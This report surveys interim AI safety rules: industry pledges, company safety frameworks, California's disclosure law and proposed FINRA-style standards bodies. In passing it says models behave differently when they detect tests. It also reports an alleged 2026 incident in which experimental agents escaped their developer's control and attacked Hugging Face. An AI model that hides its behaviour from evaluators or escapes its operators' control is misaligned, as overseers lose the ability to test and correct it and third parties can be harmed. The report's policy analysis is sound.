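# Interim AI safety rules proposed by industry while standards and evaluation methods are developed

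## What interim AI safety rules are and where they came from

Interim AI safety rules are meant to govern the most capable AI models until agreed safety standards or fuller regulation replace them. AI companies wrote most of the existing rules, some as individual company policies and others as pledges signed by several companies. Since January 2026, a California law has also required large developers to write and publish their own safety documents. The case for interim rules is that AI is developing faster than standards and regulation.

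AI companies release new models every few months, and sometimes faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records that four leading laboratories each released a major model between 17 November and 11 December 2025. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. Standards take far longer. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, allows up to three years on its default track and two on its accelerated one. National standards bodies first hold a three-month vote on whether to start. A proposal needs a simple majority of the committee's participating members, at least five of which must also nominate experts. A working group then drafts the text. At the end, two thirds of the participating members must vote yes, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative.

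*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, says AI standards are hard to set mainly because the technology moves so fast. Researchers keep finding new ways to attack AI systems, so good testing practice has to change along with the models. A safety standard that took three years to agree could describe tests for models that nobody uses any more. Governments face a similar problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but harm may occur while governments wait for conclusive data.

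### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February 2026, were frontier models when they came out. Which models qualify changes as newer ones overtake them, so rule writers look for more stable criteria, such as the computing power used in training, the cost, or the developer's revenue.

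A standard is a specification, agreed through a recognised process, against which someone can check a product or an organisation. For example, anyone with a tape measure can check a freight container against ISO's dimensions. Standards for assessing frontier AI, by contrast, "remain nascent", according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and outside evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts that they negotiate separately with each developer.

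An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might check whether a model can break into a practice computer network. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests when making decisions about releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that the tests have become harder to trust because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two.

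A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and reduce severe risks. Many frameworks contain "if-then" commitments, in which the company promises to apply certain safeguards before going further if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to summarise how it tested the model, what the tests showed and which safeguards it applied. A card might describe a test in which testers asked the model for help in making a pathogen, how often the model complied, and what filters the company then added.

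A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. In 2023, for example, several AI companies promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated images.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Interim rules differ in their contents, but the more useful way to sort them is by author and enforcer. There are four forms.

| Form | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them | Example |
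|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | One developer | The same developer | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Joint pledge | Several developers, often with a government as host | Nobody | The White House commitments of 2023 |
| Industry-funded body | An organisation that the industry pays for | That organisation, often under government supervision | FINRA, which polices stockbrokers in the United States |
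| Disclosure law | Each developer writes its own safety rules; the legislature makes publication a duty | The state | California's SB 53 |

The last form, a disclosure law, is the least familiar. It lets the state act against a company that publishes no framework or lies about following the one it published, but the company still decides most of what the framework contains. Under ordinary regulation, a public authority also writes the substance of the rule. The list therefore leaves out ordinary regulation, which interim rules are supposed to precede and which critics would like in their place.

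The forms can overlap. A joint pledge may be largely a promise that each signatory will write a company policy, as in Seoul in 2024. An industry-funded body belongs in the third row only if it can hold its members to commitments, and the best-known one in AI was not set up to do that.

### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight promises that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made in July 2023 at the urging of the Biden administration. The companies promised to "red-team" every major release, which means having people inside and outside the company attack the model in search of dangerous behaviour. The tests were to cover hacking, bias, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and help with biological, chemical and radiological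 weapons. The companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model), and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They would develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models. It is hard to say what would count as breaking the remaining two promises, which were to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

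The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they did not apply to a new model that only matched the best one available.

The companies meant the promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. They set no end date and named nobody to judge whether a given regulation was close enough. The same document describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", so the signatories were promising to run tests while accepting that the methods were unfinished. The administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined that September: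 Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

One of the eight promises was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. By the end of July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, sets out plans for safety research, best practices and information-sharing, with an early emphasis on a public library of evaluations. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to their safety. The founders wrote that "further work is needed on safety standards and evaluations", and later interim rules start from the same premise.

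The TIME headline *AI Leaders Create Industry Watchdog as Government Scrutiny Grows* called the Forum a watchdog, while Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as a trade organisation that might be the first true AI lobby. "Watchdog" was too strong, because the founding announcement gave the Forum no power to penalise members or make them do anything.

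Company policies began the same autumn, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy ties safeguards to a model's abilities, and in May 2025 the company applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, to some of its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly comparable frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic says its policy encouraged them, according to the news report *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*. The timing is consistent with that claim, but a company's account of its own influence may be unreliable.

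Safety frameworks became an international commitment in May 2024, when 16 organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each signatory to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

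That last promise went well beyond the 2023 White House commitments, which named no circumstance in which a company had to stop. The Seoul wording also covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so companies that had only caught up were no longer exempt. But each company set its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate". It could change its approach as the science developed if it publicly explained why, and it could withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do disproportionate harm to its business. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop common thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

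The phrase "interim steps" comes from Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025). The company proposed legally requiring the largest developers to publish their frameworks and system cards while others worked out standards and evaluation methods, "a process that could take months to years". California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is a disclosure law of this general kind. Anthropic praised it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

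The most recent step was another joint pledge, an accord that the heads or senior executives of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

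"Interim" has had more than one meaning. The 2023 signatories meant the period until regulation. In 2025 Anthropic meant the period until standards and test methods were developed, which could happen without regulation or after it. The 2026 accord has no definite end point.

### Where the positions part

Four positions have grown out of this history. Some people want a disclosure law, some want an industry-funded body to write and enforce standards, some think pledges are enough without new law, and some want governments to set binding rules now. Part of the disagreement is about how far to trust companies or the state, which no evidence will settle, but much of it is about facts.

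It is unclear how long the interim will last. A weak rule does little harm if it covers a gap of some months, but if the gap runs to many years, the rule is in practice the regulation, and people will reasonably judge it as such. It is also unclear whether companies will keep promises that nobody enforces, particularly when keeping one would mean delaying a product while a competitor releases. Outside auditors might make up for the missing enforcement, but only to the extent that they can check companies without an agreed standard.

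The last disagreement is over how interim rules affect any law that might follow. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster on the 2023 commitments, said the promises might show legislators what kind of regulation the industry would support, or might "forestall regulation" because Congress would feel less need to hurry if companies were already behaving well. Forestalling here means adopting a voluntary rule to make a stricter law less likely. It is difficult to detect from outside because a company that wants to prevent a law may sign the same pledge as one that sincerely wants a stopgap.

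Many who welcomed the pledges expected law to follow. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the 2023 promises a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that the Seoul commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". By contrast, when President Trump signed the 2026 accord, he told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

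## The case for a disclosure law built on company-written rules

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a disclosure law covering the largest AI developers. The government would hold them to their own published safety rules but would not decide how safe a model has to be. Anthropic argued that the methods for measuring safety are changing too fast to write into law.

A month earlier, Republicans in Congress had wanted a ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the ban "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, 2025). The July proposal described what such a standard might contain.

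### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic details the scheme in a two-page outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, and an accompanying announcement. Congress, a state or an international body could adopt the scheme. It would cover only companies that build the most capable models. Legislators would identify these models by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Anthropic's only example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. It had discussed these numbers internally, invited start-ups to comment on them, and wanted legislators to review them periodically.

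Each covered company would have to write and follow a "Secure Development Framework", Anthropic's term here for a safety framework. It would explain how the company assesses and reduces two kinds of catastrophic risk: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model doing significant harm by acting on its own, against the intentions of its developers and users. Other misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers, falls outside both categories.

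The company would have to identify the models its framework applies to, describe its tests and safeguards, name a corporate officer responsible for the framework, and explain how employees can raise concerns and how the company may change the framework. Before releasing a model, the company would separately confirm that it had put the framework into practice. It would also have to keep old versions of the framework for at least five years, but none of these requirements would set a level of safety.

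The company would post the framework on its website. It would also publish a system card with each new model and whenever it gave an existing model a substantial new ability. It could black out trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security, as long as it briefly identified and justified each omission. It would also certify publicly that it was complying. The outline does not require anyone outside the company to check that certification.

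Intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance would be illegal. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the company would first have 30 days to correct them. Anthropic also intended the ban to help employees who report lies about the framework, since they would be reporting a legal violation and existing whistleblower protections would apply.

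Axios described the scheme as light-touch, which is fair. The outline doesn't even require companies to report accidents. California's SB 53, which took up many of the same ideas, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the California State Senate.

### Why disclosure might come before standards

Standards are slow to develop. A legislature that does not want to wait for them could write specific tests into the statute, but Anthropic says evaluation methods go out of date within months. Companies would then spend their time on obsolete tests because the law still required them.

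In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might misbehave on its own. The company did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. In his view, a law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks.

Anthropic's proposal is some evidence for this. Its 2025 list of risks left out criminal hacking, and a year later Amodei cited cybersecurity as the clearest case of a frontier model posing a real danger. A statute that copied the list would have needed amending within a year.

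Disclosure avoids part of this problem because it needs no settled test. A law can require a company to publish the tests it ran without taking a view on whether they were good ones. If researchers invent a better test in the spring, the company can use it in the summer and describe it in the next system card, and the legislature doesn't have to do anything. (The price of this flexibility is that a bad test satisfies the law too.)

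People disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic argued that published frameworks and system cards would also give policymakers evidence for deciding whether further rules were needed. In a statement earlier in 2025, Anthropic pointed out that frontier companies were not required to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", and that some had none. Companies without a policy would have to change the most under a disclosure law.

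Each company would test its own models by its own methods, so a reader could not easily rank two companies by their system cards. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's abilities to their potential effects in the world. Legislators would therefore learn a good deal about what companies do but less about how dangerous the models are.

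Finally, Anthropic argues that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing what they now publish by choice, which they might be more tempted to do as models become more powerful. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic similarly argued that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition intensified.

This is right about the documents but only partly right about the promises in them. The 2025 outline requires a company to have a framework at all times, but the framework must include a process for changing it. Companies do revise their frameworks, and nothing in the outline prevents them from making the frameworks worse.

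Another limit is that a company can put its boldest promises in a document that the law does not require. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. Keeping a legal filing separate from a statement of ambition is still sensible.

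### Company rules as drafts of regulation

The idea that company rules could prepare the way for public ones predates Anthropic's proposal. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that widespread adoption of good scaling policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and presented the policies as a first step that concerned companies could take themselves.

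In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who was helping to refine such policies, argued that they made effective regulation more likely. They would give regulators information about existing practice and give companies experience with procedures that a law might require. They would also make it more respectable to say that serious precautions might be necessary. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they would make regulation harder. He did not think they could replace regulation, because some companies would never adopt them, oversight would be poor, and the public ought to demand more safety than developers would volunteer.

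That is a prediction about politics, and Christiano said he was no expert on politics. He relied partly on conversations with people who knew more about policy, and he had mostly seen company policies proposed where the likely alternative was less action. The argument is much weaker if the alternative is a binding law.

In his post, Christiano also estimates that a very good policy, well implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A commenter called this "wild" and later put the reduction nearer to 1.25 times. Christiano explained in the same discussion that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI as well. The tenfold figure is therefore weak evidence of how much companies would reduce the risk by following their own rules.

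A year later, Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, worked out what one of these rules might look like. The "if" is a tripwire, an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In his example, it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests setting that chance at above 10% for a person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Under the "then", the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it, and must wait if it cannot meet both conditions.

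That tripwire is hard to test for. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody should run it. Researchers could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. Most testers in 2024 used question-and-answer tests, which are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them probably can't replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

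Karnofsky's case for letting companies go first rests on this uncertainty. Companies could try different tests and safeguards and find out which were practical. People who expected dangerous abilities soon and people who doubted they would ever come could accept the same commitment, since it would require little beyond testing as long as models remained far from the tripwire. He thought governments could give companies incentives to write if-then commitments, but that it was probably too early to prescribe particular ones. Anthropic's disclosure law closely follows that approach.

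Karnofsky wrote that developers should end up under stricter regulation than they would choose for themselves. In his example timeline, companies would publish and test commitments for a year or two, and work on formal standards and outside audits would pick up after that. Regulation could follow once the practices were mature enough, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", which would have been around September 2026. Agreed standards still do not exist. Karnofsky also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His arguments do not depend on that, but two of the main statements of this position come from people with a stake in the same company.

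### Two developers under the law

In a hypothetical example, a legislature has adopted Anthropic's example figures, and two companies, Northgate and Tern, have each finished a model that can give a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Northgate earns $400 million a year from its models and spends $2 billion on research. Tern earns $20 million and spends $150 million. Both models meet whatever criteria the legislature has added for computing power and performance.

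Northgate is above the thresholds. Before release, it must publish a framework, name the responsible officer and confirm that it has put the framework into practice. On release, it must publish a system card and certify that it has complied. Tern is below the thresholds and has none of these duties. If it falsely tells customers that it tested whether its model would help with weapons, the disclosure law doesn't apply, although ordinary law against deceiving customers might.

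Anthropic wanted the exemption to spare start-ups and small developers whose models pose little risk. Most small companies probably fit that description, but Tern does not, and more companies like it may emerge. Karnofsky expected any given set of AI abilities to become cheaper to produce, which would bring in more developers. Regular review of the thresholds could help if the reviewers lower them as costs fall. Anthropic's later proposal, from June 2026, raises the revenue threshold to $500 million. Northgate would still qualify under that proposal, but only because of its research spending.

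The exemption weakens the common suspicion that Anthropic wants regulation to hold back its competitors. *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason about Amodei's June 2025 essay, argued that Anthropic would face less competition if he got his way. That charge fits the July proposal poorly, since Tern would be exempt and Northgate would have to do the paperwork. A better reason for suspicion is that the law would require very little that Anthropic was not already doing. A rule that the main companies it covers already follow is easy to pass and may not change much. Anthropic itself described the proposed framework as akin to its Responsible Scaling Policy and to the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

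Suppose Northgate's framework is weak. It promises that before each release, staff will ask the model fifty biology questions, and a vice-president will read the results and decide what to do. The model scores higher than most biologists. The vice-president reads the results and releases the model with no extra safeguards. Northgate reports all this in the system card and truthfully certifies that it followed its framework.

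Northgate hasn't broken any rule. The outline doesn't give any official the power to reject a framework for being too weak. It also doesn't define what makes a catastrophic risk "unreasonable", though the word sounds like a safety standard.

Suppose instead that Northgate has a strong framework. In it, the company promises to run a trial in which untrained volunteers attempt laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. It also promises not to release the model if the volunteers who use it do clearly better. A week into the trial, a competitor announces a release date. Northgate's managers cancel the trial, release the model and certify that the company followed its framework.

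That certificate is a lie, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if Northgate does not correct the problem within 30 days. Northgate also failed to follow its framework, as the law requires. Yet it may well have learned more from one week of the trial than from fifty questions. Northgate can be penalized for breaking its own promise, but it would have faced no penalty if it had promised almost nothing.

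A commenter on Christiano's post, who had helped draft the testing methods in Anthropic's policy, worried in 2023 that criticism might accidentally reward companies for saying and doing as little as possible about safety. The commenter wanted critics to name the companies with no policy and say that they were worse. A disclosure law deals with silence more directly, because it would require covered companies to publish something. But it would not prevent vague rules, and legal penalties for false statements could make vagueness more attractive. Existing frameworks already differ in how specific they are. Karnofsky noted that in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic specified which safeguards went with which abilities, while Google DeepMind left the choice to be made case by case. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a rule that leaves decisions to be made case by case.

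### Whether public scrutiny can supply the pressure

Defenders of disclosure reply that Northgate would have to publish its fifty questions. Scientists could say the test was useless, journalists could report it, and legislators could ask why a company with $2 billion to spend on research had done no better. Christiano thought published policies would give outsiders a focal point for debate and pressure to improve. Anthropic hoped companies would compete to look responsible.

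Outsiders can assess a company's safety framework only if the company publishes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against a long list of criteria. The rationale was that frameworks will inevitably have shortcomings while risk management standards are immature, and that outside assessment can expose these shortcomings and encourage companies to fix them.

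A dispute in February 2026 is a better test, because it concerned a particular release. OpenAI's framework said that if a model posed a high cybersecurity risk, it called for special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category. Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards and had broken California's law. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

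The speed of the challenge supports the defenders' case. Without a public framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the release with. But OpenAI had written the rule, and when it turned out to be unclear, OpenAI explained its meaning in a document released with the product. To prove that a statement was misleading, a state would first have to establish what the framework had required.

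The complaint was about inconsistency, which a critic can show without any agreed standard by comparing a company's promise with its conduct. It is harder to show that the promise was too weak in the first place, because that requires a view of how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards are enough, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found no clear methods for deciding either. Like the law, scrutiny is therefore more effective against the Northgate that promised a proper trial than against the one that promised fifty questions.

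Customers are unlikely to put much pressure on AI companies over safety. Someone who buys an AI coding assistant wants it to write good code, and bears only a tiny share of the harm if a stranger uses the same model to make a pathogen. Some large buyers may care about a supplier's reputation, but serious pressure would have to come from governments, courts and the company's own staff.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how courts might treat a company's public assurances. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it controlled tests of such models and failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims. If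 they are true, OpenAI's public statements gave the state a standard to hold the company to, as defenders of disclosure would hope.

The rest of the complaint offers less support for such a disclosure law. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of refusing to give details. That figure emerged in an investigation after the attack. A system card due at release would not have covered experimental models still in testing, and Anthropic's 2025 outline included no duty to report incidents. The complaint's caption also cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so a state may be able to pursue misleading safety claims without a separate disclosure law.

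Amodei now accepts that disclosure is not enough, but he still thinks it was right for 2023 to 2025, partly because the risks were unclear and partly because most policymakers would not have agreed to more. In June 2026 he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation, and Anthropic (2026) proposed giving a government agency ways to block dangerous releases. This is roughly what supporters of disclosure said would happen, with evidence leading to stricter rules. But Amodei's main example is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic knew about because it had built and tested the model, and no disclosure law was needed to reveal it.

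## The case for an industry-funded standards body

A disclosure law gives nobody the power to tell a company that its safety tests are too weak. In 2026, Google and the head of its AI laboratory proposed giving much of that job to a private body funded by AI companies and supervised by a government agency. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to set up a similar body without the government.

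The plans borrow from FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers in the United States.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses securities professionals, monitors daily trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

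Lawyers call this kind of body a self-regulatory organisation. Congress has also used the model for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists its key features as compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what the body does. FINRA's rules bind its members with the force of law, but the SEC must approve them and can delete or rewrite them. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

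FINRA can censure, fine, suspend or expel a firm, and bar individuals from the business. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion is a severe penalty because most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA to operate legally, whereas an AI company expelled from a voluntary standards body could go on selling its models.

### What Hassabis and Google proposed

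Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. The body would identify frontier models by their scores on benchmarks that it keeps up to date. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for hacking ability, biological threats and other serious dangers, and would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests. It could also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

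Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. This requirement could apply to foreign models and to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Hassabis expected the companies to help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. He wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

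He did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. The White House commitments of 2023 were similarly vague about when they would end. If the companies have a say in that decision, the voluntary phase could last a long time.

A month earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. At first, each developer would publish a safety framework and, before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Outside auditors would check each year whether the developer had followed its own procedures. Audits of the models themselves would begin after FARO had adopted technical standards.

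FARO's members could initially be the developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that other rules already use. Google considers the threshold a poor measure of danger and wants a capability test to replace it promptly. That test would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not a model's tendency to act against its developer's wishes, which Hassabis's tests would partly cover.

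The two plans would affect Northgate, the hypothetical company whose weak framework consisted of fifty biology questions and a vice-president's judgement, differently. Google's plan would require more of that framework, including tiered risk thresholds and matching safeguards. But Northgate would choose the thresholds, and FARO would have little basis for calling fifty questions inappropriate until it had its own standards. Hassabis's body would run its own tests and might well discover that Northgate's model could help a novice make a pathogen. During the voluntary phase, though, Northgate could decline the review or release the model anyway.

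| | FINRA | Hassabis's body | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | Industry |
| Who must take part | Most brokers who deal with the public | Nobody at first; later, developers releasing frontier models in the US | Developers of frontier models |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight, no agency named | An agency such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy |
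| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Independent directors and industry representatives, no ratio given |
| Penalties | Censure, fine, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | None specified |

Both proposals copy FINRA's model of industry funding and government supervision. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the AI proposals, since they do not explain who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding. He would let the body impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervising agency.

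### Why industry might do it better

The simplest argument for a private body is money. Thomas estimates that a very good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. A body outside the civil service could offer market salaries, and AI companies can afford those salaries and the extensive computing power needed for large-scale testing.

The companies also have most of the people who know how frontier models work and fail. Thomas suggests that the companies lend staff to the committees that draft the rules, while the body's permanent employees, who have no loyalty to any one developer, run the tests. Each company would have reason to want its competitors examined closely, because a rule burdens some companies more than others.

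Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter, which is faster than ISO or a legislature could manage. Common tests would also make companies easier to compare.

But a self-regulatory body that can move quickly may not do so. Thomas points out that, without pressure, its best course would be to write one set of rules that satisfied its legal duties and then stop. He proposes that the supervising agency be able to request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body fails to respond adequately. This is a good remedy, but the agency would need enough expertise to write a credible rule, and the shortage of such expertise in government was one of the reasons for having a private body.

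Congress could in principle give a public regulator the same advantages, as Thomas concedes, by funding it from a levy on industry, exempting it from civil-service pay scales and letting it make rules faster. But he argues that Congress has never done this for a direct regulator, while it has repeatedly done so for self-regulatory bodies. The case for a private body therefore depends partly on what American politics will allow, and it would be weaker in a country that could pay its regulators well.

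In the meantime, the United States improvised. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. With a standing body and published tests, companies would at least know in advance what they had to pass.

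### What became of the September talks

Hassabis's idea was popular at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

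That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

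On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body derived from Hassabis's proposal, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

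At the end of September, SAFA was still a plan. 李 describes a working group that was drawing up lists of possible leaders, some of whom nobody had yet contacted. The possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2023 that company policies would make regulation more likely, and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. The group had not decided who could join, or whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the US government's AI testing and standards centre. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources.

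SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and decide who is qualified to audit a laboratory. It would also spell out what companies' earlier voluntary promises required in practice, which could help settle disputes over their meaning. When the Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI's framework meant, no outside body had the authority to interpret it.

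Still, SAFA would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. Without a law, it cannot make membership compulsory or give its rules legal force, and the founders' plan includes no agency to supervise it. Stan reports that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been defined. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the same companies' earlier joint body, doubted that such organisations solve the problem. This person also thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new ones to respond to public worry.

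### Meta's objection

Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Meta's published position helps to explain why. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta rejects review before release and argues that the United States could lose its lead through a delay of even a month. Hassabis's review could take about a month.

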